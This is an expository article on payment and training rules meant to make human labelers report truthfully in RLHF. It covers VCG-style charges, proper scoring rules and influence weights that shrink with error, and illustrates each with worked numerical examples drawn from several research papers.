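# Payment schemes for truthful labeling in RLHF and the outcomes they depend on

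## How preference labels shape a model, and why a labeler might answer falsely

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a large language model (LLM) on people's judgments of its outputs. A person, called a labeler, reads two answers to the same request and states which is better. The developer collects many of these judgments and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones labelers chose. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it suits goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone or tact. It also gives labelers some power over the finished model, and the developer cannot see directly whether they answer honestly or carefully. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed ways to make honest answers the labelers' best choice, some of them through payments that depend on the trained model. These payments are awkward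 because the model that determines the amount does not yet exist when the labeler answers.

### From one comparison to a deployed model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One output bluntly tells the user to practice the slides, get some sleep, and stop overthinking. The other is warm, acknowledges the stress, and suggests one practice run and then rest. A labeler sees the request (the prompt) and both outputs and marks the warm one, and this recorded answer is a preference label.

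The reward model is a function that gives each output a single number. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to labels, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeler picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose the warm answer scores 2 and the blunt one 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the probability that a label favors the warm answer is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, and equal scores give one half. In training, developers start with the labels and search for the scores that make those labels as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 labels on this pair favor the warm answer, the best-fitting gap is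 about 1.

Developers then use the scores to adjust the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. They raise the probability of high-scoring outputs but penalize movement away from the starting model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for outputs unlike those in its data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here $r$ is the output's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely, all other outputs are ignored, and λ is 0.5, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the warm answer by $e^2$. The fine-tuned policy then gives the warm answer 88 percent of the time, although only 73 percent of the labels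 favored it. Optimization can therefore amplify whatever the labels contain, including errors.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the labels themselves. DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and uses the labels for the same purpose.

After training, the developer evaluates the new policy. The developer may measure its win rate, the share of test prompts on which judges prefer its output to an older model's. If the results are good enough, the developer deploys the model, and users' reactions provide further evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the trained model's performance is a delayed and noisy indicator of any one labeler's effort, because developers train on a mix of many people's labels and evaluate the model on dozens of metrics.

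RLHF is now one of several methods used after a model's initial training. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves a model on tasks with checkable answers. Human labels matter most for tasks without checkable answers, where false labels are also hardest to catch.

### Steering the model and saving effort

Rawat writes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Such labelers give bad labels for two different reasons. Some care how the finished model behaves and misreport to steer it, while others care only about their pay and save effort.

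A labeler can steer the model by exaggerating their views, without reversing them. Suppose ten labelers answer a long run of comparisons like the one about the presentation. Nine lean toward warm answers and pick them 73 percent of the time. The tenth leans toward blunt ones and picks the warm answer only 27 percent of the time. If all ten answer as they feel, warm answers win 68 percent of the labels, and the fine-tuned policy (with λ again at 0.5) gives warm answers about 83 percent of the time. If the tenth labeler instead marks the blunt answer every time, answering falsely in roughly a quarter of the comparisons, the policy's figure drops by about four points, to 79 percent.

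Real labelers waver between outputs, so they can overstate a preference by choosing the same output every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) contains a result for the limiting case in which labelers' choices involve no chance, so they can misreport which output they favor but not how strongly. In that limit, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which nobody can gain by lying.

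Labelers may do the same with numerical ratings. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) describe a user who rates an LLM's responses from 0 to 10 and enters an extreme score to pull the overall rating toward a moderate opinion. They also cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to give their forecast more influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share the cost of a single fine-tuned model, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city with different specializations. Each group reports an entire reward function, and can pull the model toward its preferences by reporting a more polarized one than it holds. They prove that this benefits the group in most circumstances if it isn't charged for doing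 so. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can spoil the policy almost completely.

Liu and colleagues consider labelers who have no such aims but are tired or lack expertise, and who drift into answering at random to save effort when nobody monitors them. In their model, a labeler treats each comparison either carefully, in which case the label follows the true preference probability, or carelessly, in which case it is a coin flip. Careless labels favor neither answer, but they still change the policy because they weaken every preference found in the careful labels. If half the labels on the presentation pair are coin flips, the warm answer's share falls from 73 to 62 percent, the fitted score gap from 1 to 0.47, and the policy's probability of a warm answer from 88 to 72 percent. Liu and colleagues cite several works that put noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets, though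 where people legitimately disagree, it is hard to say how much of that noise comes from carelessness.

A payment scheme that discourages labelers from steering the model can still fail to discourage carelessness. Charging labelers for their influence relies on their having a stake in the model, and a contractor who will never use it has none. Sun and colleagues note in passing that, without payments, a group that values all outputs equally gets the same benefit from every possible report. Such a labeler has no reason to lie, but also no reason to read two long answers when flipping a coin is quicker. Charging for influence would not help and, if anything, would make complete indifference the cheapest report to give.

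Rewarding labelers for care doesn't ensure that they answer truthfully. A company might repeat a comparison without telling the labeler and pay a bonus if the two answers match. A labeler who flips coins will miss the bonus half the time, but one who reads attentively and always reports preferring the blunter answer, regardless of their actual judgment, will get it every time.

These motives can overlap, because money can also be a reason to lie deliberately. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, point to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who falsely claim the required demographics or devices to get better-paid work. Like the careless labeler, these workers want pay, but they choose their answers as deliberately as someone who wants to steer the model.

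### Rules for training, rules for payment, and two kinds of truthfulness

The proposals borrow their vocabulary from mechanism design, the part of economics that asks which rules make it worthwhile for people to reveal what they know or want. Sun and colleagues split the arrangement into two parts. A training rule is the procedure that turns all the reports into one fine-tuned policy. A payment rule is the formula that fixes what each party receives or owes. The provider announces both, the parties report, and each ends up with

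$$u_i = v_i - p_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the average score that party *i*'s true reward function gives the policy's outputs, and $p_i$ is the party's charge. If a party scores warm answers at 0.8 and blunt ones at 0.2, a policy that is warm 88 percent of the time is worth 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 0.73, to that party. A charge of 0.05 leaves it with about 0.68. A party gains from a false report when the report raises its value by more than it raises its charge.

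Three colleagues share an office thermostat and would like it set to 18, 20 and 23 degrees. The method that turns their requests into one setting corresponds to the training rule, and the way they split the heating bill corresponds to the payment rule. If they average the requests and everyone asks for the temperature they want, the setting is 20.3 degrees. The colleague who likes 23 can raise it to 22.7 by asking for 30.

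If the colleagues use the middle request instead, honest requests give 20. The colleague who wants 23 changes nothing by asking for 30, and asking for less than 20 could only make the room colder. No colleague can get a better temperature by lying, whatever the other two request. Economists call this dominant-strategy truthfulness, or strategyproofness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to labelers, so that no labeler can increase their expected benefit from the final policy by labeling falsely, whatever the others report.

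The guarantee holds only if people want what the rule's designer assumed they want. A colleague who cares about comfort has no reason to lie under the middle-request rule, but one who wants to have named the chosen number might guess that 20 will be chosen and ask for that. Hao and Duan similarly prove that if each labeler wants their own report to be selected, taking the median no longer makes labelers truthful, and their reports can converge on an arbitrary number.

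Equilibrium truthfulness is a weaker property, requiring only that truthful reporting is best for each person if everyone else is truthful. Suppose two friends have visited the same two cafés, and someone asks them separately which was noisier and buys them both lunch if their answers agree. If one friend will answer honestly, the other does best to be honest too, as long as finding a café noisier makes it likelier that the friend also found it noisier. But if one friend always names the first café out of laziness, the other does best to name it too, and they both get lunch whichever café was noisier. Whether such a scheme produces truthful labels therefore depends on what labelers expect from other labelers, whom they may never meet.

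### Truth about taste and truth about fact

What counts as a truthful report depends on the question. When the question is a matter of taste, such as whether a blunt or a warm answer is better, a truthful report states the labeler's own preference. Liu and colleagues stress that the data for such questions typically contain no "true label". For Kleine Buening and colleagues, truthful labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the labeler's own reward function, and misreported labels follow those of a different reward function. No single label can therefore be identified as false. An honest labeler with a score gap of 1 in favor of warmth will still choose the blunt answer about 27 times in 100. Dishonesty shows only in the frequencies, and recognizing it there requires already knowing the labeler's real preferences.

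Other comparisons have a right answer. Hao and Duan (2026) imagine a navigation service that asks whether live traffic data indicate congestion on a certain route between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. One output states that the road is congested, and the other that it is clear. Labelers report a probability instead of just choosing an output, based on what they can see from where they are, and road sensors later show which output was correct. Here a report is truthful if it states what the labeler believes, even if it turns out to be wrong.

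A labeler can gain by reporting falsely even when reports are checked against a known outcome. In an example from Hao and Duan, the reward is a weight, the influence that a labeler's reports will have in the next round. The platform compares each report with the outcome, which is 1 for congestion and 0 for none. It gives full weight to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to one more than 0.2 but at most 0.5 away, and no weight to one farther away. If a labeler believes that the probability of congestion is 0.6, an honest report is 0.4 away if there is congestion and 0.6 away if there is not, so its expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. A report of 0.8 earns full weight if there is congestion and none otherwise, so its expected weight is 0.6, twice that of the honest report.

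A question about taste can also be factual if it asks about other people's taste. In Hao and Duan's earlier paper, labelers estimate how likely it is that one output is better than the other, and the platform learns which was better from its customers' experience after deploying the policy. A labeler who likes blunt advice but expects most users to want comfort could truthfully name one output as their own preference and the other as the one users will prefer. Later evidence from users can check only the second answer. Labelers may also have no settled preference to report, which raises a doubt about every scheme that treats honest reporting as the goal.

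### Three positions

The proposals disagree about what should keep a labeler honest. Sun and colleagues charge each party according to how its report changes the trained model they all share. Liu and colleagues would have the company base pay on substitute evidence it can gather without waiting for the trained model, such as a labeler's consistency or agreement with an expert. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and would instead change the training rule so that a labeler gains little from a false report.

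## The case for charging each party for its effect on the trained model

To discourage people from exaggerating how much a shared decision matters to them, economists use a VCG payment. It lets people report whatever they like but charges each person for the loss that their report causes the others. The payment is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed versions of the idea between 1961 and 1973. Sun and colleagues adapt it to fine-tuning, where the reports come from the provider's clients, the groups who share one fine-tuned model.

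### What the provider maximizes

Each group reports its reward function and its size, which is the number of members who share those preferences. The provider uses sizes to give a department of 70 people more weight than one of 30, but a group may overstate its size. Scores cannot be negative, and all groups use a common scale so that none can gain weight by multiplying all its scores by ten. In one version of the model, each group's highest score is 1, and in the other, its scores add up to 1.

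The provider then looks for the policy π with the highest total

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(\pi) - D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $w_i$ is the size of group *i*, $v_i(\pi)$ is again the policy's average score for that group, and $\pi_0$ is the initial model. The divergence $D$ is the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a weight λ. With the KL penalty, the best policy has the same form as with a single reward model, except that the size-weighted sum of the groups' scores for an output replaces $r$ in $e^{r/\lambda}$.

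Suppose there are two possible outputs, A and B. The initial model gives each a probability of one half, λ is 1, and there are two groups with one member each. Group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.5. Group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. If both tell the truth, the summed scores are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so A gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.378. The policy is worth 0.378 × 1 + 0.622 × 0.5 = 0.689 to group 1, and 0.622 to group 2.

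### Exaggeration without charges

If group 1 reports a score of 0 for B, the summed scores are equal and A's probability rises to 0.5. Group 1 then gets 0.750 by its true scores instead of 0.689, and group 2 drops to 0.5.

This lie illustrates a general result by Sun and colleagues, who prove that a group can gain by misreporting its scores whenever its true scores are all above zero and at least two of them differ. If scores are scaled so that each group's highest is 1, the group only has to report a slightly lower score for its least favorite output. The provider then moves probability from that output to all the others, each of which the group likes at least as well. The group benefits whatever the other groups report, so it doesn't need to know anything about them.

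A group whose lowest score is already zero cannot do this, but it may still gain by changing its score for an output in the middle of its range. Sun and colleagues derive an expression for how a small change in one reported score affects the group's value. On the same scale, if that effect is not exactly zero for some output scored between 0 and 1, and the divergence is smooth and curved enough, the group can do better than reporting truthfully. They argue that an exact zero is unlikely. Group 2 in the example is an exception because it scores one output at 0 and the other at 1, so it cannot exaggerate further. A group scoring thousands of possible answers would seldom be in that position.

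Lying about size works too. If group 1 reports its scores truthfully but claims to have two members, the provider doubles its scores to 2 and 1, the sums are equal again, and A gets a probability of 0.5.

### The charge and why truth becomes the best report

To remove these gains, Sun and colleagues charge each group

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi)$$

$W_{-i}$ is the provider's total without group *i*'s value. $\pi$ is the policy the provider trains on all the reports, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the one it would have trained if group *i* had not participated. The charge is therefore the amount by which group *i*'s participation lowers the total for everyone else. Finding $\pi_{-i}$ requires an extra training run for each group or some shortcut.

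The original VCG payment does not include the penalty $D$, which is not part of any group's value. Sun and colleagues keep $D$ in $W_{-i}$ when they compute each group's charge, so it is counted along with the other groups' values. Economists call this extended version an affine maximizer payment.

In the example, a provider training for group 2 alone would give A a probability of 0.269. Group 2 would get 0.731, and subtracting the penalty of 0.111 would leave a total of 0.620. When group 1 joins and reports truthfully, group 2 gets 0.622 and the penalty is 0.030, so the total is 0.592. Group 1 pays the difference, 0.028. If group 1 instead reports 0 for B, the policy equals the initial model, so group 2 gets 0.5, the penalty is zero, and group 1 pays 0.120. After paying the charge, group 1 has 0.661 if it reports truthfully and 0.630 if it lies.

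The table repeats the calculation for other reports and shows how the charge comes to exceed the gain. In each row, group 1 reports a score of 1 for A and group 2 tells the truth.

| Group 1's reported score for B | Probability of A | Value to group 1 | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.269 | 0.634 | 0.000 | 0.634 |
| 0.75 | 0.321 | 0.660 | 0.007 | 0.654 |
| 0.50 (true) | 0.378 | 0.689 | 0.028 | 0.661 |
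| 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.719 | 0.066 | 0.653 |
| 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.630 |

The proof that truth always wins takes only a few steps. Subtracting the charge from the group's value gives

$$w_i v_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$$

Group *i* cannot affect the last term, because it depends only on the other groups' reports and the initial model. The first two terms add up to the provider's total $W$, calculated with group *i*'s true scores and size, so the group wants the provider to choose the policy that maximizes this total. The provider maximizes the total it calculates from the reports, which is the same total when group *i* tells the truth. Both totals use the other groups' reports as given, so the argument holds even if other groups lie. In the example, the lie lowers the provider's total from 1.281 to 1.250, and group 1's net result falls by the same 0.031.

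Sun and colleagues also prove that a truthful group never does worse by taking part. In the table's first row, group 1 declares A and B equally good, which leaves the policy as it would be without the group. Group 1 then pays nothing and gets a value of 0.634, less than the 0.661 it gets by telling the truth and paying the charge. They also prove that the charge is never negative, so the provider never has to pay a group.

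Because of the penalty, a group can owe a charge even when its report benefits the other group. If group 2 had exactly the same preferences as group 1, each group's report would move the policy toward the output they both prefer, but the penalty would grow by more than the other group gained, so each would still owe 0.026. Part of the charge is therefore for moving the model away from its starting point, and its size depends on the λ the provider chose. The charges also don't have to cover the cost of training. In the original example, group 2 pays 0.122 and keeps 0.500, and the provider collects 0.150 in all, whatever it spent.

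The proof also assumes that scores and money have the same units. Every member's highest score counts as the same amount of money, however much the model matters to that member. If the model is worth twice as much to group 1 as its scores imply, the group ends up with 1.350 if it reports truthfully and 1.380 if it lies, so it again gains by exaggerating.

### How much freedom the provider has

Sun and colleagues show that neither a flat subscription nor an equal split of the training bill would work with this training rule, though a provider might prefer either for its simplicity. This follows from a result they call payment equivalence. If two payment rules both make truthful reporting best for each group whatever the others do, the two charges to any group can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. That amount may depend on the others' reports and on the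 initial model.

Comparing reports of 0.50 and 0.49 for B shows why. The charges must be set so that group 1 doesn't gain by reporting 0.49 when its true score is 0.50, or by reporting 0.50 when its true score is 0.49. These conditions limit the difference between the two charges to a narrow range, which shrinks to a single value as the reports get closer together. Adding up the differences over many small steps determines the difference in charge between any two reports. In the example, every truthful payment rule must charge 0.092 more for a report of 0 than for a report of 0.5. A flat subscription charges the same for both reports, so group 1 would lie.

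The argument holds only if small changes in the reports produce small changes in the policy. Sun and colleagues prove this for the KL divergence and one other common penalty. Group size can't change in small steps, since it must be a whole number. But a group that scores every output equally has no effect on the policy at any size, so reports with different group sizes can be connected by gradually changing the scores until they are equal, switching the size, and then gradually changing the scores again.

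The provider can still raise or lower the whole schedule of charges, within limits. If no charge may be negative, no truthful payment rule can charge less than the affine maximizer payment. The provider can sometimes add almost nothing to that payment if truthful groups must never lose by joining. Sun and colleagues construct a case in which a group wants only an output that the initial model almost never produces and everyone else dislikes. The group gets almost nothing from the final model, so any noticeable extra fee would leave it worse off.

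This argument depends on a training rule that adds up the groups' values. Some developers would rather protect the least satisfied group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The provider's total then can't be split into one group's share and everyone else's. A truthful payment may still exist for such a rule, but the general test, cycle monotonicity, requires checking every possible loop of misreports. Sun and colleagues leave simpler conditions to future work.

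### Tests on Llama-2 and the effect of noise

To test whether exaggeration benefits a group in the training of a real language model, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 for two tasks. In the first, the model answered users' requests, and one group valued harmlessness while the other valued humor. In the second, it summarized Reddit posts, and one group valued faithfulness while the other valued overall quality. Existing reward models stood in for the groups' true preferences, and the researchers made up the group sizes, in ratios of 3:7, 5:5 and 7:3.

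The experiments tested two kinds of lie. A group either reported a multiple of its true size or exaggerated its preference by adding to its own scores and subtracting some of the other group's, which requires knowing what the other group wants. Training a new model for every combination of reports would have been expensive, so the experiments used one model trained on each reward model and merged the two by averaging their parameters in different proportions. The provider then chose from this finite set of merged models. Both lies raised the value the group got from the chosen model, but in every setting the charge rose enough that telling the truth gave the group the best result after the charge.

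The proof already guarantees that last finding for any fixed set of candidate policies, as long as the provider finds the best one. The experiments show that simple lies can benefit the party telling them on real reward models when there is no charge. They can't show whether people would understand the charge or know their own preferences well enough to report them. They also leave out the errors of an actual reinforcement learning run, which may not reach the best policy.

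Choosing from a finite set also produces ties between truthful and false reports. In another test, with three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, the first group could overstate its size by half and get the same model, charge and net result (0.43) as with a truthful report. Reporting double its size changed the model and lowered the group's net result to −1.83.

Sun and colleagues also simulated five groups choosing among ten outputs, without a language model. A group that moved 0.1 of its score from its least to its most preferred output gained 0.018 in value on average, but ended up 0.0056 worse off after the charge. When it moved only 0.001, it lost about 0.00001, and moving twice as much almost quadrupled the loss. The charge therefore deters large exaggerations but deters small ones only very weakly. The table for group 1 shows the same pattern, with net results that change little when the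 group's report is close to the truth.

Because a group loses little by misreporting slightly, measurement error can make a small lie profitable. The provider may have to estimate a policy's value from a sample of outputs or use a slightly inaccurate version of a group's reward function. Sun and colleagues prove that if the scores the provider uses are within ε of the reported ones for every output, a group of size $w$ can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ on average by misreporting its preferences. They expect groups to stay honest when finding a profitable lie would cost more than that. For a single member and an error of 0.05, the limit is 0.1, about three times what group 1 loses by lying in the example, so the limit doesn't rule out a profitable lie. It also holds only if the error stays within ε on every output, including unusual ones, where reward models are least reliable.

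### Charges based on answers people can give

Nobody could write down a score for every possible output of a language model, and labelers normally give only comparisons. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and list the case where groups supply only pairwise comparisons as future work. Two other research teams base VCG charges on simpler answers.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask each labeler to divide 100 percent among the candidate answers to a question. The developer pools these opinions into one distribution and fine-tunes the model on answers drawn from it. Some pooling rules are easy to manipulate. In their example, one labeler gives two answers 60 and 40 percent, and all the others give them 20 and 80. The developer takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales, so if everyone reports honestly,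 the pooled opinion is about 33 and 67 percent. However many other labelers there are, the lone labeler can change this by reporting about 87 and 13 percent instead. The lowest figures are then 20 and about 13, which rescale to 60 and 40 percent, the lone labeler's true opinion.

Their remedy is to choose the pooled opinion that minimizes the total distance from all the reported opinions, and to charge each labeler

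$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, \bar{P}) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

where $P_j$ is labeler *j*'s report, $\bar{P}$ is the pooled opinion and $d$ is a measure of distance. The charge is the extra distance that labeler *i* puts between the others and the pooled opinion. Take just two labelers, with opinions of 60 to 40 and 20 to 80, and use the KL divergence as the distance. The pooled opinion is then the plain average, 40 to 60. The first labeler is 0.081 away from it and pays 0.092, for a total loss of 0.173. By reporting 100 to 0, that labeler could make the pooled opinion match their own exactly, but the charge would rise to 0.335.

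This formula doesn't include a trained policy, so the developer can calculate the charge for a question as soon as everyone has answered it, without training a model that excludes labeler *i*. But the charge works only if labelers care about the pooled opinion, and someone who wants to steer the model cares about what the model will do. Fine-tuning can amplify preferences, as in the earlier example where a 73 percent preference became an 88 percent probability. With fine-tuning that strong, a labeler who wants the finished model to give the warm answer 73 percent of the time should want a pooled opinion of about 62 percent. Truth is therefore not guaranteed to be optimal for this labeler, as it would be if they wanted the pooled opinion itself to be 73 percent.

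Park and colleagues did not test the charge in their experiments. They acknowledge that most RLHF today involves no such charge, and suggest that a government could impose it as a tax or that a large AI company could use negative payments. In their model, a labeler is worse off whenever the pooled opinion differs from their own, and also pays the charge, so the formula gives no one a reason to participate.

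*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) calculates payments from ordinary pairwise comparisons. In its setting, a local electricity market, a grid operator asks households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. Households find it hard to put a price on the inconvenience but can say which of two schedules they prefer. The operator asks each household for a series of these comparisons, fits a cost function to its answers with the Bradley-Terry model, and uses the estimated costs to choose a schedule and calculate VCG payments. The operator pays the households instead of charging them, because they bear the costs of shifting their use.

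Since the operator knows the costs only approximately, answering truthfully is only approximately the best strategy. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household's gain from answering falsely is at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of questions. Asking four times as many questions roughly halves this bound. When the operator alternates between asking questions and running the market, the average gain per round also shrinks toward zero, but more slowly.

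A simulation tested this with households whose true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. After 1,000 questions each, a household that answered as though its parameters were 0.2 higher gained up to 0.22 when the operator paid each household its stated cost, but at most 0.01 with VCG payments. The simulated households' answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

Landolt and colleagues find that noisy choices between pairs can provide enough information to calculate a VCG payment, which is useful for RLHF because nobody has to report a full reward function. The conditions are harder to meet. Each household's cost must be a weighted sum of *d* known features, the operator must already know how random people's choices are, and each household must answer more than $d(d+1)/2$ questions. With 1,000 features, each person would have to answer about half a million questions.

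The operator must also estimate each household's costs from that household's answers alone, whereas RLHF developers usually pool everyone's labels into one reward model. Other results from Park and colleagues suggest that this obstacle is smaller for people who label a lot. They took the five most active labelers in a Reddit summarization dataset, with 5,373 comparisons each, and fitted reward models that shared most of their parameters but had a separate final part for each labeler. These models predicted the labelers' choices better than a single shared model did. A labeler who answers only 50 questions would give the developer far less data.

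### Clients who pay and labelers who are paid

The hospitals and departments in Sun and colleagues' model pay to join because they want to use the trained model. A hired labeler expects to earn money and would be unlikely to accept a job that charged them. The company can instead offer a fixed wage and subtract the charge from it. Payment equivalence allows this because a wage set in advance doesn't depend on the labeler's own report. If group 1 were a single labeler with a wage of 0.2, they would receive 0.172 for reporting honestly and 0.080 for the lie. Including the value of the trained model to the labeler, honesty would still be better by 0.031, as before.

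The wage must be at least as large as the largest possible charge. Suppose it is only 0.05, and the company pays nothing when the charge is higher because it can't make labelers pay for having worked. An honest labeler then receives 0.022, for a total of 0.711 including the value of the model. A labeler who reports 0 for B receives no payment but gets a model worth 0.750. Lying is profitable again because the labeler loses only 0.05 of the 0.120 charge. The company can't fix this by raising the wage of anyone who faces a high charge, because the wage would then depend on the report.

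A larger wage still doesn't help with a labeler who has no stake in the model, because reporting indifference remains the cheapest option and lets the labeler keep the full 0.2. The company would have to give most hired labelers a stake, for instance by tying their pay to how well the finished model performs.

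## The case for paying or penalizing by measured results

The developer can pay labelers according to how well the finished model performs, or ask them to predict which outputs users will prefer and pay them according to how accurate those predictions turn out to be. Both approaches reward labelers for being right about a realized outcome, meaning evidence that the developer observes after training or deployment and that doesn't come from the labels. A labeler who likes blunt answers but knows that most users like warm ones therefore earns the most by labeling according to the users' preferences.

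### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a labeler believes that users will prefer the warm answer with probability $P$, and reports a probability $q$. The developer later records a 1 if users preferred the warm answer and a 0 if they preferred the blunt one. Under the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, the labeler's loss is the squared difference between the report and this outcome. The expected loss is

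$$P(1-q)^2 + (1-P)q^2 = (q-P)^2 + P(1-P)$$

The second term on the right reflects the labeler's uncertainty, which the report doesn't affect. The first term is zero only if the labeler reports what they believe. If their belief is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Squaring the distance between report and outcome is essential here. If the loss were the unsquared distance, an honest report would have an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 1 only 0.30, so labelers would do best by always claiming to be certain.

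A proper scoring rule gives experts their highest expected payment when they report the probability they believe. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, draws such a rule as an upward-bending curve that plots the expert's expected payment against the event's probability. Each possible report is a straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability and lies on or below it everywhere else. An expert who reports truthfully is paid, on average, the height of the curve at their belief, while one who misreports is paid the height of a lower line at that point. Any curve of this shape gives a proper scoring rule, so a developer can choose how steeply payments vary without removing the incentive to report truthfully.

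### Influence that shrinks with error

In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan use the quadratic score to decide how much influence each labeler has. Labelers start with a weight of 1. In each round, which might last a week, the developer takes the weighted average of their stated probabilities for each pair of outputs, trains the policy on these averages with DPO, and learns from customers which output was better. It then updates every labeler's weight:

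$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \left(1 - \alpha \, \ell_i^t\right)$$

Here $\ell_i^t$ is labeler *i*'s average squared error in round *t*, and α is the step size, which sets how much errors reduce a labeler's weight. All the weights fall over time, but those of accurate labelers fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

The new weight decreases in direct proportion to the quadratic loss, so a labeler maximizes their expected weight by reporting their true belief. Hao and Duan measure a labeler's benefit by the sum of the labeler's weights over all rounds, so labelers in their model want only high weights. A false report would lower the expected weight in the next round and, because each weight is a multiple of the last, in every later round.

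The proof requires that the outcome of one round reveal nothing about later rounds. Suppose instead that a win for the warm answer also meant that users' tastes are easy to predict. The labeler would then gain more from having a high weight after a warm win than after a blunt one, so they would do better by reporting a somewhat higher probability of a warm win than they believe.

The developer wants to predict nearly as well as the most accurate labeler, without knowing in advance who that is. Hao and Duan measure its shortfall as regret, the squared error of the weighted averages minus that of the best single labeler, added up over all $T$ rounds. They prove that with $N$ labelers

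$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \frac{9 \alpha T}{8}$$

A small step size makes the first term large because the developer takes a long time to discount poor labelers. A large one makes the second term large because the developer overreacts to chance errors. The two terms balance at

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{T}}$$

which gives a bound of $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. Since the bound grows with the square root of $T$, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. With a plain average of all reports, it may never shrink. Hao and Duan show this with a case in which one labeler is always exactly right and the others are so far off that the average stays badly wrong.

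With 5 labelers and 100 rounds, the step size is about 0.12. Suppose two of the labelers correctly believe that the warm answer has a 70 percent chance of winning each comparison. One reports 0.7 and the other always reports 1. By the last round, their expected weights are 0.081 and 0.027, so the truthful labeler has three times the influence of the exaggerator.

The regret bound is much weaker over 100 rounds. It allows a total regret of about 27, or 0.27 per round, while a labeler who always reports 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25 per round. Reducing the bound to 0.027 per round would take 10,000 rounds, or almost two centuries of weekly updates. The developer may do far better than the bound in practice, and shorter rounds would help, but the proof doesn't guarantee useful accuracy within a normal training project.

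Hao and Duan ran a simulation based on summaries of Reddit posts. With 5 labelers and 100 rounds, the weights came to rank the labelers by accuracy. With 100 labelers, the average regret fell toward zero over more rounds, but it stayed well above zero when the developer used the average or the median instead. The researchers generated both the labelers' preferences and the "true" preferences at random. The simulation therefore shows that the weights pick out reports that match the outcomes used to score them, but it can't show whether customers provide reliable outcomes or whether people would respond to the weights by telling the truth.

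### From customers' preferences to road sensors

In their 2026 paper on mobile crowdsourcing, Hao and Duan keep the same update, step size and bound, but labelers instead predict a physical fact, such as the congestion in the earlier navigation example or the use of a radio channel. California has nearly 40,000 road sensors, whose data reach navigation platforms only after a delay. These sensors would record the same traffic whatever policy the platform had trained, so labelers' results no longer depend on the policy. Hao and Duan say ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, have no comparable way of checking answers. This version therefore has a much more reliable outcome but applies to fewer of the questions RLHF developers ask.

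They also prove that the scheme tolerates some errors in the outcome data. If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most ε, a labeler's best report is within ε of their belief. For example, if sensors are wrong 10 percent of the time, a labeler who believes congestion has a probability of 0.7 should report 0.66, the probability that the sensors will record it. The errors must be independent of what labelers report. Road sensors plausibly meet this condition, but customers reacting to a policy trained on the labels may not.

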